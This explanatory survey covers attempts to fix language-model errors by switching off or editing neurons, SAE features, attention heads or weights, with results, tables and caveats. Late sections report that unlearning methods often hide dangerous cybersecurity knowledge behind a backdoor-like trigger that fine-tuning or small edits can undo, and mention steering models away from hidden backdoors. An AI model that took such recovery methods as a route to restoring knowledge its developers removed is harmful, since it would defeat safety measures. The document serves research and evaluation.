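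The models made more errors on a harder task, in which they had to say which of several intervals contained a number. With little or no reasoning, Llama 4 Maverick was right 76.0% of the time, DeepSeek v3.1 81.4% and GPT-5 92.4%. With extensive reasoning, every model that offered it scored at least 99.8%. The models answered with letters that stood for the intervals, so some mistakes may have come from matching letters to intervals rather than from comparing numbers.

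Models do worse on short, ambiguous questions. In August 2025, *Which one is larger?* tested 3.11 against 3.9 once on each of ten combinations of model and setting. Only three chose 3.9, all of them among the six with reasoning. The four without reasoning, including GPT-5, all failed. OpenAI's small open model gpt-oss-20b was right at its highest reasoning setting and wrong at the two lower ones. An 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model wrote 5,788 tokens over more than 12 minutes and still got it wrong. The pair may be unusually difficult because Python's version numbers are so common in training text.

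Even a little reasoning improved accuracy in repeated trials. A user in the forum thread tested GPT-5 models on 5.9 = x + 5.11. GPT-5's chat model, which doesn't reason before it answers, was right 4 times out of 50, while GPT-5 at its minimal reasoning setting was right 47 times out of 50. The two smaller GPT-5 models, also at minimal reasoning, were right every time.

The leading models of 2026 answer the original question correctly. In *Is 9.11 bigger than 9.9?*, a poll by the AI company Opper, Gemini 3.5 Flash, GPT-5.5, Grok 4.3 and Claude Fable 5 all answered no and explained why. In another Opper poll, GPT-5.4, MiniMax M2.5 and the small model Ministral 14B were also right, but one model still claimed that 9.11 was larger. Models also still differ on longer numbers. *Numeracy in Large Language Models* found that Claude Opus 4.6 maintained at least 90% accuracy on much longer decimals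 than GPT-5.4 or Gemini 3 did.

Correct comparisons of 9.11 and 9.9 are also becoming less informative because the question is so well known. Claude Fable 5's explanation in the Opper poll mentioned that people commonly confuse such decimals with version numbers. Less familiar pairs, such as 31.8 and 31.11, are a better test of whether a model can compare decimals.

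## Which other errors have been repaired by changing a few neurons or features?

Researchers have made similar repairs to a job classifier that relied on gender, an image model misled by written words, a chat model that answered in the wrong language, and models that failed on two-step questions. Only the wrong-language repair switched off neurons, while the others changed SAE features, attention heads or a weight matrix.

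Some of these repairs remove an interfering signal from a model that would otherwise get the answer right, as suppressing Llama's Bible-verse neurons was meant to do. The others supply a step missing from the model's computation, for instance by copying in activations from an easier question.

A gain from copying an activation from another run is weaker evidence of what the model could already do than a gain from setting a unit to zero. The copied activation may contain the missing fact, or even the final answer, while setting a unit to zero can only uncover an ability that the model already has.

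### A job classifier that relied on gender

Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, built a classifier with a known flaw and then tried to remove the flaw. The classifier used activations from Pythia-70M, a very small language model, to tell professors from nurses by their biographies. Every professor in the training set was a man and every nurse was a woman, so gender alone was enough to classify them. On a test set with equal numbers of men and women in each profession, the classifier got the profession right 61.9% of the time.

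Their method, SHIFT, relies on human judgement. They scored SAE features by integrated gradients and found 67 that mattered to the classifier's answers. For each feature, they read the texts that activated it most and checked which tokens became more or less likely when they switched it off. They judged 55 of the 67 features irrelevant to a person's profession, including some that promote words associated with women, and set all 55 to zero.

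The table gives results on the balanced set, in percent. The predictions of a classifier that ignored gender would match gender 50% of the time. The last column is the lowest accuracy among the four groups (male professors, female professors, male nurses, female nurses).

| Version of the classifier | Profession correct | Answer matches gender | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9 | 87.4 | 24.4 |
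| 55 features removed, chosen by people | 88.5 | 54.0 | 76.0 |
| The same, then retrained on the biased data | 93.1 | 52.0 | 89.0 |
| 55 features removed, chosen with balanced data | 88.5 | 54.3 | 62.9 |
| 55 neurons removed, chosen with balanced data | 75.5 | 73.2 | 41.5 |
| Trained on balanced data from the start | 93.0 | 49.4 | 91.9 |

Removing the features eliminated about 70% of the classifier's errors. People had chosen those features without seeing any balanced examples, yet removing them worked as well overall as removing features chosen with such examples, and better for the worst group. This is a clear case of interference, because the classifier could already use evidence about the job itself and did so once the gender signal was gone.

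Marks and colleagues also tried SHIFT with neurons, but gave up because they could interpret almost none of them. Even when they used balanced data to choose the neurons, the improvement was much smaller than with features. That comparison disadvantages neurons, because removing 55 neurons is probably a smaller edit than removing 55 features. In the same paper's tests on subject–verb agreement, fewer than 100 features accounted for most of the model's performance, while about 1,500 neurons accounted for half. Marks and colleagues also count any single coordinate of a layer's output as a neuron, so their result doesn't show how well the hidden units of the MLPs would do.

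The paper reports no tests of whether the edit damaged other abilities. Such damage hardly matters for a classifier with one task, but a chatbot without these features might have trouble choosing between "he" and "she".

A forum post, *SHIFT relies on token-level features to de-bias Bias in Bios*, argues that the test was too easy. Ten of the 55 features sit directly after the embedding layer, before the model has done any processing, so they can respond only to individual tokens. Removing just those ten raised accuracy to 85.6% overall and 72.3% for the worst group, while removing the other 45 gave 84% overall and 58.5% for the worst group.

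The post also reports a remedy that needs no SAE. Deleting pronouns and titles such as "Mr" and "Mrs" from the biased biographies, then training a classifier on the first layer's activations, gave 93.7% accuracy. With activations from layer 4, which Marks and colleagues had used, accuracy was 86.5%, slightly below SHIFT's. But this remedy requires knowing that gender is the problem. Marks and colleagues designed SHIFT for cases in which nobody knows the unwanted signal in advance, and this experiment couldn't test that because they had introduced the signal themselves.

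### Written words that mislead an image model

CLIP is a family of models that match images with written descriptions. Text in a picture can easily mislead them. For example, a model shown a picture of a firearm with the word "banana" on it gave "banana" a probability of 96.8%.

Hufe, Venhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Dyslexify*, traced this error to attention heads. CLIP collects information about the whole image in one special token, and the researchers trained probes to read the written word from that token's activations at each layer. The word abruptly became readable in the second half of the layers. Attention layers made it easier to read, while MLP layers tended to make it harder, so the team looked for a repair in the attention heads rather than in neurons.

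To find the right heads, they added text in a strip at the bottom of 10,000 photographs and measured how much of each head's attention to the image went to that strip. They then switched heads off one at a time, starting with the highest score, and kept each change only if it improved accuracy on images with misleading text. They stopped before accuracy on ordinary images fell by one percentage point. They ended up switching off 8 of 144 heads in the smallest model and 29 of 288 in the next size up, ViT-L. Switching off a head meant zeroing only what it added to the special token.

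The heads were chosen on computer-generated text, so photographs of real handwritten notes make a good held-out test. On 1,000 such photographs, ViT-L's accuracy rose from 54.4% to 71.0%. On sets of 180 and 110 photographs, it rose by 10.0 and 14.6 points. Accuracy on three sets of ordinary images fell by less than two points.

Switching off the heads predictably made the models worse at reading. When models of five sizes had to choose the word shown in an image from a list, their accuracy fell by between 8 and 30 points. The smallest model fell from 55.5% to 25.0% on the shorter lists. Reading interferes with recognizing a banana, but other tasks need it, and Hufe and colleagues say that the altered models are unsuitable for tasks that benefit from reading.

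The evidence of cause is better here than in most such repairs because the intervention works in both directions. Misleading text had less effect when the researchers turned the chosen heads' attention away from the image, and more effect when they turned it towards the image. The repair also helped outside the usual test sets. Misleading labels cut a skin-cancer model's accuracy on one set of images from 84.1% to 62.1%, and switching off heads chosen in the same way raised it to 81.4%.

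Hufe and colleagues also ran a text detector on each image and blurred whatever it found. On the computer-generated test, this beat their own method by 1.7 to 10.8 points at every model size, with almost no loss on ordinary images. But blurring requires extra processing for every image, whereas switching off heads requires none once someone has chosen them.

Suppressing SAE features can make the same repair. *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders* (2025) compared ordinary images with copies that had misleading words added to find features linked to text, then suppressed those features in the last layer. Accuracy on three sets of misleading images rose from 66% to 72%, from 63% to 67%, and from 54% to 79%. An existing defence, which adds a trained token to CLIP's text input, scored 73%, 66% and 83%. Combining the two methods raised accuracy on the third set to 88%, so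 they seem to correct partly different mistakes.

### Answers in the wrong language

Llama-3-8B often answers in English when someone writes to it in another language. Nie, Schmid and Schütze (2025), in *Mechanistic Understanding and Mitigation of Language Confusion in English-Centric Large Language Models*, tested it in 14 languages other than English and found that only 35.7% of the lines it wrote were in the right language. Setting 100 neurons to zero raised that share to 77.8%. This repair is the closest in this section to the one Meng and colleagues made in Llama.

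The error begins with the first token in the wrong language. To test how much that token matters, Nie and colleagues replaced it with the one that a version of Llama trained on multilingual conversations would have written, then let the original model continue. Changing this one token was often enough to keep the model in the right language, and accuracy over all 15 languages, including English, rose from 39.9% to 73.3%.

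They next looked at which tokens the model favoured at each layer just before the switch. English tokens dominated the early and middle layers even when the model went on to answer correctly. In those cases, tokens in the user's language overtook them in the last few layers, while in the failures English tokens stayed ahead.

To find the neurons responsible, they scored each one by how much it raised the probability of the first wrong-language token:

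score = log p(token with the neuron's output) − log p(token without it)

Both probabilities come from converting the residual stream at the neuron's layer into output probabilities, skipping all later layers. The highest-scoring neurons were mostly in the last layers. The method may partly explain this, since a late neuron's output goes almost straight into the final answer, while an early neuron acts mainly through later layers. But the layer-by-layer measurements also point to the last layers.

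Nie and colleagues chose 100 neurons in three ways:

- Taking the neurons that appeared most often among the 300 highest-scoring ones for each failure left accuracy at 35.8%, essentially unchanged.
- Taking the neurons with the highest total scores raised it to 67.1%.
- Taking the neurons whose scores were much lower in the multilingual version of Llama raised it to 77.8%.

The neurons chosen by the first method repeatedly had high scores for the mistake, but switching them off did nothing, so a high score doesn't guarantee a repair. These neurons are also a stricter control than random ones would be, because the gain from the other two sets can't come from switching off just any 100 high-scoring neurons.

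The method that worked best compares the model with a version that no longer makes the mistake, and anyone who has that version could use it instead. Choosing the neurons with the highest total scores worked somewhat less well, but it requires only the original model.

Accuracy on held-out questions, from a different source than the ones used to choose the neurons, rose from 39.9% to 74.3%, so the repair carried over to new questions, at least within the same language. Accuracy on two other tasks fell only slightly, from an average of 46.4% to 44.9% at judging whether one sentence follows from another, and from 98.4% to 98.2% at telling positive from negative text. The edited model's output was also slightly more predictable to another language model than before, which suggests that it was at least as fluent.

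These tests do not show, however, whether the model's longer answers became less accurate. The main measure checks only which language each line is in, so a fluent but false answer in Korean counts as a success. In the two accuracy tests, the model classifies text rather than writing longer answers.

Accuracy also varied greatly between languages, reaching 97.1% in Portuguese and 95.3% in Italian but only 50.0% in Japanese and 40.3% in Korean. The edited model came within five points of the multilingual model, which averaged about 98%, in only three of the 14 languages (Portuguese, Chinese and Italian). Nie and colleagues' own figures therefore don't support their description of the repair as on par with multilingual training for most languages.

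The repair removed a signal rather than supplying a missing step, although Nie and colleagues describe the error as a failure to move from English into the user's language. Setting neurons to zero cannot teach a model Portuguese. Where the repair worked, the model could already produce the right language, and the suppressed neurons were pushing its output toward English. In Japanese and Korean, something more than those neurons must have kept the model from producing the right language.

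### Supplying a missing step

Language models often fail two-step questions even when they can answer each part separately. Li, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding and Patching Compositional Reasoning in LLMs*, cite earlier work in which models failed about 40% of such questions. One of their examples asks for the nationality of the creator of C. Auguste Dupin, a fictional French detective. Llama-2-7B answered France, but Dupin's creator was Edgar Allan Poe, who was American.

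Li and colleagues sorted the mistakes on 200 two-step questions. In 36%, the model stopped after the first step, for example by naming a country when the question asked for its head of state. In 15%, the intermediate answer never became prominent inside the model, and in 14% it appeared too late to help. Another 12% were shortcuts like the one about Dupin, where the model seemed to skip the intermediate answer and respond to an association with the name in the question.

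To locate the missing step, the researchers ran the two-step question alongside an easier one that already contained the intermediate answer, such as a question about Poe's nationality. They then copied the output of one attention or MLP layer at a time from the easier run into the harder one. Copying the attention output at the last token in layers 18 and 19 boosted the correct answer most.

Their repair, CREME, makes such a copy permanent by editing a weight matrix. Let M be the matrix that produces the attention layer's output, k its input on the two-step question, and v its output on the easier question. The edited matrix M′ has to turn k into v while changing the layer's output on ordinary text as little as possible. The solution is

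M′ = M + (v − Mk)(C⁻¹k)ᵀ / (kᵀC⁻¹k)

where C summarizes the inputs that the layer receives on text from Wikipedia. For any other input x, the edit adds the same correction, v − Mk, multiplied by

(kᵀC⁻¹x) / (kᵀC⁻¹k)

This factor is 1 when x equals k and close to 0 when x has little in common with k. A rewording of the question should therefore get much of the correction, and an unrelated question very little.

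Li and colleagues made a separate edit for each question and checked how often the right answer became more probable than the model's original wrong one.

| Model | Question used for the edit | Rewordings of it |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, before | 59.5% | 35.7% |
| Llama-2-7B, after | 87.5% | 52.9% |
| OpenAlpaca-3B, before | 58.0% | 42.7% |
| OpenAlpaca-3B, after | 95.3% | 70.5% |

On the rewordings, which are the held-out test, Llama's wrong answer still had the higher probability almost half the time. The measure is also more lenient than accuracy. The researchers chose these questions because the models got them wrong, yet the right answer was ahead on more than half of them before any edit. This can happen because the measure averages the probabilities of all the tokens in an answer, while a model chooses its answer one token at a time.

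Li and colleagues tested whether the edit supplied the intermediate answer, Poe, or just the final one, since the copied output comes from a layer that may already contain some information about the United States. They asked other questions with the same first step, such as where Dupin's creator died. After the edit, Llama changed its answer from Paris to Baltimore, as would be expected if the edit had supplied Poe. Across all such questions, the probability of the right answer rose to an average of 2.3 times its original value, compared with 18 times on the edited questions themselves. Some of this gap is unavoidable, because the right answers to the related questions were more probable to begin with and had less room to rise. But the edit probably also inserted some of the final answer.

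The measured damage was small. On unrelated questions, the inserted answer became 1.9 times as probable, from an average of 0.3%. An earlier method, Memory Injection, adds the intermediate answer directly to the residual stream. It made the inserted answer almost 28 times as probable on unrelated questions. With this method, the right answer ranked ahead of the wrong one on only 63.0% of the edited questions, compared with 59.5% with no repair. A method that rerouted activations to imitate step-by-step reasoning lowered that share to 53.0%.

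*Hopping Too Late* (2024) tried to supply the missing step without an easier question. It attributes many failures to the model finding the intermediate answer in a late layer, when too few layers remain for the second step. Its remedy, back-patching, takes a token's activations from a later layer, puts them into an earlier layer and reruns the model from there, which gives the model a second pass through the layers it needs. Back-patching produced correct answers to questions that models had got wrong. In Llama models, it worked more often at the last token of the question than at the end of the phrase describing the first step.

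As a repair, however, it is seriously limited, because a user who doesn't know the answer can't tell which combination of source and target layers to trust. In the experiment, a question counted as a success if any combination gave the right answer. Llama 2 13B has 40 layers and thus 780 combinations of a later layer with an earlier one. If each had an independent 0.1% chance of being right by luck, at least one would be right on 54% of questions. The real attempts are far from independent, so luck would account for fewer successes than that, but the result shows only that a suitable combination exists.

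*Layer-Order Inversion* (2026) also questions the explanation, arguing that back-patching compensates for weak recall in the early layers. On this view, the later activations make the model more likely to recall the relevant facts, and it doesn't need to finish one step before starting the next. Back-patching would help under either explanation, so its success doesn't show which is correct.

Models now supply the missing step by writing down the intermediate answer, which works for any question they can break into parts. Once a model has written that Poe created Dupin, it can use that sentence when generating every later token, and nobody needs to copy activations or edit a matrix.

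### The repairs side by side

The table uses the held-out results where they exist. The gains measure different things, so they shouldn't be compared with one another.

| Error | Units changed | Gain | Damage measured | Simpler remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Job classifier relies on gender | 55 SAE features | 61.9% to 88.5% | None reported | Delete gendered words and train again: 93.7% |
| Written words mislead CLIP (ViT-L) | 29 attention heads | 54.4% to 71.0% | Reading down 20–30 points | Blur the text: 75.1%, against 72.2% for the repair on the same test |
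| Llama answers in the wrong language | 100 neurons | 39.9% to 74.3% | Down 1.5 and 0.2 points on two tests | Multilingual training: about 98% |
| Llama fails on two-step questions | One weight matrix, edited for each question | 35.7% to 52.9% | Inserted answer 1.9 times as likely elsewhere | Write out the intermediate answer |

In the three cases where researchers tested a simpler remedy, it worked better than switching units off, though the gender result depended on the layer used. Retraining after the SHIFT edit nearly closed the gap between the edit and the simpler remedy. But the internal repairs need no new training data and add little or no computation when the model runs. They can also reveal an unwanted signal that nobody had thought to look for, though none of these experiments began with an unknown error.

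Amplifying neurons falls between removing a signal and supplying a step. Multiplying activations by a fixed number adds no facts about a particular question, so it can only strengthen something the model already does. *NEAT* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 study by Tang and colleagues that improved written reasoning this way. It also cites work by Yu, Belinkov and Ananiadou, who found that failures in multi-step reasoning often come from neurons becoming active at the wrong positions rather than from missing knowledge. If so, the model may be carrying out some apparently missing steps at the wrong positions.

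### Reasoning models that don't stop

Models that write long chains of reasoning often keep checking the right answer after they have found it, and sometimes abandon it. Liu and colleagues' method, NEAT, uses neurons to detect when the model has finished, but it suppresses words instead of changing those neurons.

Liu and colleagues first looked for neurons that raise the probability of the token that ends the reasoning. Using 20 mathematics problems, they kept the neurons that scored highly on most of the problems and were active mainly towards the end of the reasoning. While the model reasons, NEAT compares the activations of these neurons with their average pattern at the point where reasoning normally ends. If the match is close, NEAT ends the reasoning. If it is only moderate, NEAT blocks words that tend to start another round of checking, such as "Wait", "Hmm" and "However".

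The two interventions can also work separately. On 500 mathematics problems, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B normally scored 92.2%. The table shows the results when NEAT only blocked words, with three settings for how closely the neurons had to match.

| Match needed before blocking words | Correct answers | Average length in tokens |
|---|---|---|
| No blocking | 92.2% | 3,743 |
| 0.6 | 93.4% | 3,485 |
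| 0.4 | 93.2% | 3,058 |
| 0.2 | 89.6% | 2,763 |

A lower setting blocks the words more often. Moderate blocking gained 1.2 points, or about six problems out of 500, and heavy blocking lost 2.6 points, or about 13. The gain is small and could be partly luck, since the model samples its words at random and each figure averages only three runs. The loss from heavy blocking is easier to believe, because the checks that "Wait" introduces are sometimes needless but sometimes correct a real mistake.

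With both interventions on, the method shortened reasoning by 22–28% on average in the four larger models tested and changed average accuracy by half a point or less. It therefore saves computation but repairs few wrong answers. The choice of neurons did matter, since accuracy on the 500 problems dropped to 77.8% when Liu and colleagues used random neurons from the same layers to decide when to stop.

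### An error traced but not repaired

While Anthropic was training Claude Opus 4.6, the model sometimes worked out the right answer to a problem and then repeatedly wrote a different one. The system card, the report that accompanies the model's release, includes an example from geometry. In its reasoning, the model repeatedly calculated an area of 24 cm² but gave the answer as 48. At one point it wrote, "I keep writing 48 by accident." Its final response derived 24 correctly in one line and then gave the answer as 48.

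Anthropic calls this "answer thrashing" and often found it on problems with a mistake in the training data. Here, the data wrongly marked 48 as correct, so training rewarded the model for giving that answer. When the researchers traced the answer back through the network, they found a feature for saying "48" that was already active while the model was reading the problem. A separate tool that describes activations in words gave the explanation "the standard answer is 48".

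This looks like pure interference, since the model could do the calculation but a memorized answer overrode it. The system card doesn't describe any attempt to suppress the feature, so nobody has shown that doing so would have led the model to answer correctly. Anthropic's later system card for Claude Mythos Preview also has a section on answer thrashing.

Suppressing the feature would be a good test of the explanation but a poor permanent repair. If the feature makes the model output "48" in general, suppressing it would presumably also cause errors when 48 is the correct answer. A better target would be whatever activates the feature on this particular problem. Even that would correct only one memorized answer, while fixing the wrong label before training would prevent the conflict.

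## How far does a repair reach, and what does it damage?

A repair that corrects the answer to one question may fail when the numbers or wording change, and it may make the model worse at something else. Three projects have corrected decimal comparisons by changing a model's internals. The table shows which tests each project ran, starting with those closest to the original question.

| What changes | Example | Decimal repairs that tested it |
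|---|---|---|
| The numbers | 31.8 and 31.11 | All three |
| The wording | "Which is smaller?" | Bible-verse neurons in Llama, with two question templates |
| The task | Comparing whole numbers | Last-layer neurons in Gemma |
| The length of the reasoning | Comparing prices midway through a long problem | None |
| The training | The same model after fine-tuning on customer chats | None |
| The model | A larger Llama | None |

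Even the tests with new numbers were narrow. In the tests on Llama, the shorter number was always the larger one, both in Meng and colleagues' 1,280 questions and in the five pairs in *Even Heads Fix Odd Errors*. Repairs of other errors reached a little further. Nie and colleagues switched off neurons to keep Llama in the user's language, and this also worked on questions from another source. Li and colleagues' edits for two-step questions worked less well on reworded questions.

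Suppression normally acts at every token, so its damage can build up over long reasoning yet barely show in tests with short answers. Suppose it gives each token an extra 0.1% chance of sending the model off course. A test with one-token answers would show this about once in 1,000 questions. Over 1,000 tokens of reasoning, the chance of at least one slip is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%. A model can recover from some slips, so the 63% figure overstates the harm.

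A list of neurons to suppress may still pick out the same functions after further training. Shone and Dunlap (2026) found in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* that fine-tuning reuses functions that neurons acquired in the original training. But the repair may not last, because training could also strengthen another mechanism that causes the same mistake.

The list of neurons is useless for an unrelated model, because a neuron with the same number does something else there. Only the procedure might carry over. In *Ghost Hunt*, a forum post from November 2026, Harabor, Ye and colleagues tried to steer 16 models away from backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that a trigger in the prompt sets off. No single steering intervention switched off the backdoor in every model of a family without breaking at least one of them. One steering direction, built from six questions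 that other researchers had used to detect backdoors, did no better than random directions.

### Compensation in later layers

Suppressing a component often changes the output less than its own contribution would suggest. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measured this gap for individual attention heads:

self-repair = change in the logit − change in the head's direct effect

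A head's direct effect is the amount it adds directly to the logit of the correct next token. If a head adds 0.5 and removing it lowers the logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3. Rushing and Nanda replaced each head's output with its output on unrelated text and found self-repair in models from three families. The self-repair was rarely complete and varied greatly from token to token. Sometimes it exceeded the head's direct effect, so replacing the head's output raised the correct token's logit.

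Possibly 30% of this compensation came from a step that involves no other head or neuron. Before computing the logits, the model divides the residual stream by a measure of its size. Removing a head usually makes the stream smaller, so the model divides by a smaller number, which scales up every logit. In an invented example, the correct token has a logit of 15, the head contributes 0.5 of that, and the smaller divisor multiplies everything by 1.02. Removing the head changes the logit to (15 − 0.5) × 1.02 = 14.79, a drop of 0.21 instead of 0.5.

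This rescaling can't by itself undo a decimal repair. It multiplies the logits of "11" and "8" by the same factor, so the higher one stays higher.

Small sets of neurons accounted for another part of self-repair. These neurons normally cancel some of the output of earlier components, and they cancel less when a component is removed. The sets differed between prompts. Rushing and Nanda concluded that self-repair was unlikely to have a single clear explanation.

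Ahmad and colleagues argue that later neurons were already opposing the missing signal in the intact model, so removing the signal also removes their opposition, and nothing switches on to replace it. Suppose a suspect neuron adds 1.0 to the wrong answer's lead and a later neuron subtracts 0.4 in response. Suppressing the first neuron removes both effects, so the lead falls by 0.6. Someone expecting a fall of 1.0 would think the model had compensated.

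In their true-or-false test, a later unit's contribution E to the right verdict followed a straight line:

E = c + γλ

Here λ is the strength of the earlier signal, from +1 (intact) to −1 (reversed). The constant c is the unit's contribution when the signal is neutral, and γ is its response to the signal. A unit with a negative γ opposes the signal. Of the 81 units that the signal could reach, 68 responded reliably, and 52 of those 68 opposed it. Lines fitted to the results at three signal strengths also predicted the results at strengths in between fairly well.

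The two studies disagree about how predictable compensation is. If Ahmad and colleagues are right, some of the noise in earlier work came from standard ablation removing a different amount of signal on each prompt. They could also partly predict the size of a unit's response from the model's weights alone. They attribute at most 4.5% of the compensation they examined to rescaling, far below Rushing and Nanda's 30%. But they chose units whose output favours or opposes words for truth and falsity, while Rushing and Nanda measured heads on a million tokens of general text. The law Ahmad and colleagues propose may hold for narrow judgments and still leave much of the variation on ordinary text unexplained.

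In either case, the suppressed neurons may have contributed to the error even if the wrong answer remains, because other components may have sustained it.

### Importance, location and the effect of an edit

A neuron can carry information that the model doesn't use. Antverg and Belinkov (2021), in *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models*, examined the 768 output values (not MLP neurons) that represent a word at one layer of multilingual BERT, an older model. They ranked the values by how well each revealed grammatical properties such as tense and number, then changed the top-ranked ones to see whether the model's predictions changed.

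Two of the rankings came from probes, which are classifiers trained to read the property from the values. The third, simpler ranking compared each value's average between groups such as singular and plural words. It did not help probes especially well, but it was better than the other two at finding values that the model used. Meng and colleagues chose their 500 neurons by descriptions, which are likewise evidence of what a neuron carries but not of whether the model uses it.

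Even a correct account of where a model stores something may not show where to change it. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, studied 652 facts that GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, could recall. To locate each fact, they used causal tracing:

1. Give the model a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in the city of", and record its activations and the probability of the right answer.
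2. Add random noise to the tokens that name the subject. In this example, the probability of "Seattle" falls from 0.923 to 0.001.
3. Put the recorded activations back at a few neighbouring layers, and measure how much of the probability returns.

Hase and colleagues found that ROME, a method that rewrites a fact by editing one MLP weight matrix, did not work best at the layers that restored the most probability, where tracing would place the fact. At layer 6, where ROME normally operates, the correlation between the tracing result and the success of the edit was −0.13. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing results raised this only to 94.8%.

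ROME can evidently override a fact by editing a layer other than the one where the fact is mainly stored. The same could happen with an error, so a successful repair doesn't show that the error began where the researcher intervened. ROME has more freedom than suppression, because it calculates whatever change will produce the new answer, while suppression only sets neurons to zero. A successful repair by suppression is therefore somewhat better evidence of what those neurons were doing.

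An edit's location may matter more for how well the edit lasts than for whether it works at first. *Mechanistic Unlearning*, a 2025 conference paper, found that edits differed starkly in robustness depending on which method had located the edited components. So two repairs could correct the answer to the original question equally well but hold up differently when the question is reworded or the model is retrained.

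### Damage from a few units

*The Achilles' Heel of LLMs* provides the most extreme evidence of damage, from a search of 21 models for the smallest set of units that would cripple each one. Three units were enough for Qwen2.5-72B, raising its perplexity on Wikipedia text from 10.2 to about 22,400. Two models with 32 billion parameters were much more robust. One needed 28 units and the other 45, and their perplexity rose only to about 800 and 100, respectively.

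Most of these units are coordinates of the vector that an MLP adds to the residual stream, not the MLP's hidden neurons, so zeroing one stops the entire layer from writing to that dimension. The experimenters also masked values in the MLP's hidden layer, where zeroing a value switches off a single neuron. In Llama-3.2-3B, masking the 100 top-ranked values raised perplexity from 13.5 to 16.5, and masking 1,000 raised it to 498. The smaller Llama-3.2-1B was more fragile, and masking only ten values raised its perplexity from 17.9 to 73.6. A neuron-level repair is thus less likely to destroy a model than the headline result suggests, but masking a few badly chosen neurons can still do serious harm.

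Testing neurons one at a time would not reliably reveal the harm from suppressing them together. In Llama-3.2-1B, removing any three of the four critical units left perplexity below 25, but removing all four raised it to 1.6 million. Standard importance scores would not have predicted this damage either. In three models of about 70 billion parameters, masking up to 1,000 units with the largest activations or gradients raised perplexity only modestly. Researchers should therefore check for damage with the whole group suppressed, exactly as it would be in the repair.

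Lesser damage can be hard to recognise because the model still answers fluently. The Chinese technology outlet 新智元 reports an example from Shone and Dunlap's research in *Anthropic拆穿AI假遗忘！46万神经元动几十个，黑客知识就复活* (2026). When they intervened on the neurons that helped a model recall who wrote *One Hundred Years of Solitude*, it named Jorge Luis Borges, another famous Latin American writer, instead of Gabriel García Márquez. A Llama without its Bible-verse neurons might likewise misquote scripture convincingly. Shone and Dunlap found that it usually takes changes to many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong.

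Harabor and colleagues found that multiple-choice benchmarks can miss the damage that steering does to written answers. A steered model may still choose the correct option even if it can no longer write a good paragraph.

A more selective edit can reduce the damage. The method in *Precise In-Parameter Concept Erasure in Large Language Models* (2025) breaks the vectors in a model's MLP weights into features and removes only those linked to an unwanted concept. On Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1, it was up to 38% more robust than leading alternatives and up to 31% more specific, meaning it did less harm to other knowledge. It was only modestly better at removing the concept itself, so a comparison of removal alone would have missed most of the benefit.

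### Hidden or removed?

Developers use unlearning methods to make a model forget dangerous knowledge, such as how to attack computer systems. Researchers have tried many times to recover the knowledge these methods were supposed to remove, which they haven't done for most repairs. Shone and Dunlap tested published models that had been made to unlearn cybersecurity knowledge, and concluded that most of the methods appear to hide the knowledge rather than removing it.

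The test contained 1,987 multiple-choice questions. According to 新智元, some models scored close to 25% when they had to choose a letter, which is no better than guessing. Shone and Dunlap then dropped the letters and compared the probabilities each model gave to the full text of the four answers. Of 23 models, 14 ranked the right answer first on most of the questions they had answered correctly before unlearning.

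The methods hid the knowledge in two main ways:

- Some acted like a backdoor, with cybersecurity text as the trigger that disrupted the model's computation. The methods that looked most successful on the ordinary test were of this type.
- Others let the answer form in the middle layers and pushed it down near the output. Neurons that are active on all text became 3 to 50 times as strong, and hundreds of times as strong under one method.

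In several models, restoring a few dozen of roughly 460,000 neurons to their earlier state moved some right answers back to first place. For two of the methods, removing one direction from the activations raised the share of right answers ranked first from 32–47% to 72–84%.

These results support one premise of neuron-level repair by showing that a small change inside a model can mask knowledge and another can uncover it. They also suggest that a repair may only mask an error. Suppressing neurons during a run leaves the weights behind the error intact. Deleting the neurons' output vectors removes some of those weights, but the tokens, attention heads and other neurons that favoured 9.11 remain.

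Rewording test questions can reveal problems that a standard test misses. Microsoft Research's *AI models told to forget can still be made to remember* (2026) describes a controlled study in which models seemed to have forgotten information until researchers changed the questions and used strategic prompts.

Further training is a harder test. *The case for unlearning that removes information from LLM weights*, a forum post, favours this test because a model that resists every known trick may still fail against a new one. 新智元 reports that in 2024 Deeb and Roger fine-tuned unlearned models on some of the facts they were meant to have lost, then asked about other facts that could not be inferred from the first set. Accuracy returned to as much as 88% of its original level. Another post, *bitter lessons from distillation robustifies unlearning*, attributes such recoveries to the fact that most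 methods change the weights very little, so fine-tuning only has to reconnect a capability that is still there.

No attacker is trying to bring back a decimal error, so masking it could be good enough for everyday use. The greater risk is that the error returns by accident, for example if a company fine-tunes the repaired model on software manuals full of version numbers. Developers would need to repeat the decimal tests after every round of training.

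### How much evidence is enough?

Suppose a repaired model answers n new questions without a mistake. If its true failure rate is p and the questions are independent, the chance of this result is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5% gives the highest failure rate that the result leaves plausible at 95% confidence:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For large n, this is close to 3/n.

| Independent questions, all correct | Failure rate could still be as high as |
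|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 5 | 45% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

One prompt run 1,000 times at a temperature of zero belongs in the first row. At a higher temperature, the repeats measure how often random sampling produces a wrong answer to that prompt, but they set no useful limit on failures on other prompts. The limit also applies only to the kind of question in the sample. Three hundred correct answers on pairs like 9.8 and 9.11 would leave the failure rate on pairs like 9.3 and 9.47 unknown.

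Questions that resemble one another count for less than their number suggests. Meng and colleagues' 1,280 questions used 16 combinations of decimal endings, with 80 questions for each. If results within a combination have a correlation of 0.1, the effective number of questions is

1,280 / (1 + 79 × 0.1) ≈ 144

The margin of error on an accuracy of 76% would then be about 7 percentage points instead of 2.3. The rise from 55% to 76% would still be well beyond that margin, but the extra one to three points from also suppressing date and phone-version neurons would be much harder to tell from chance.

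Searching through many candidates can also turn up some that match only by chance. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) is named after a 2009 experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found brain regions that seemed to respond to the emotions shown, because the researchers had tested many regions without correcting for chance matches.

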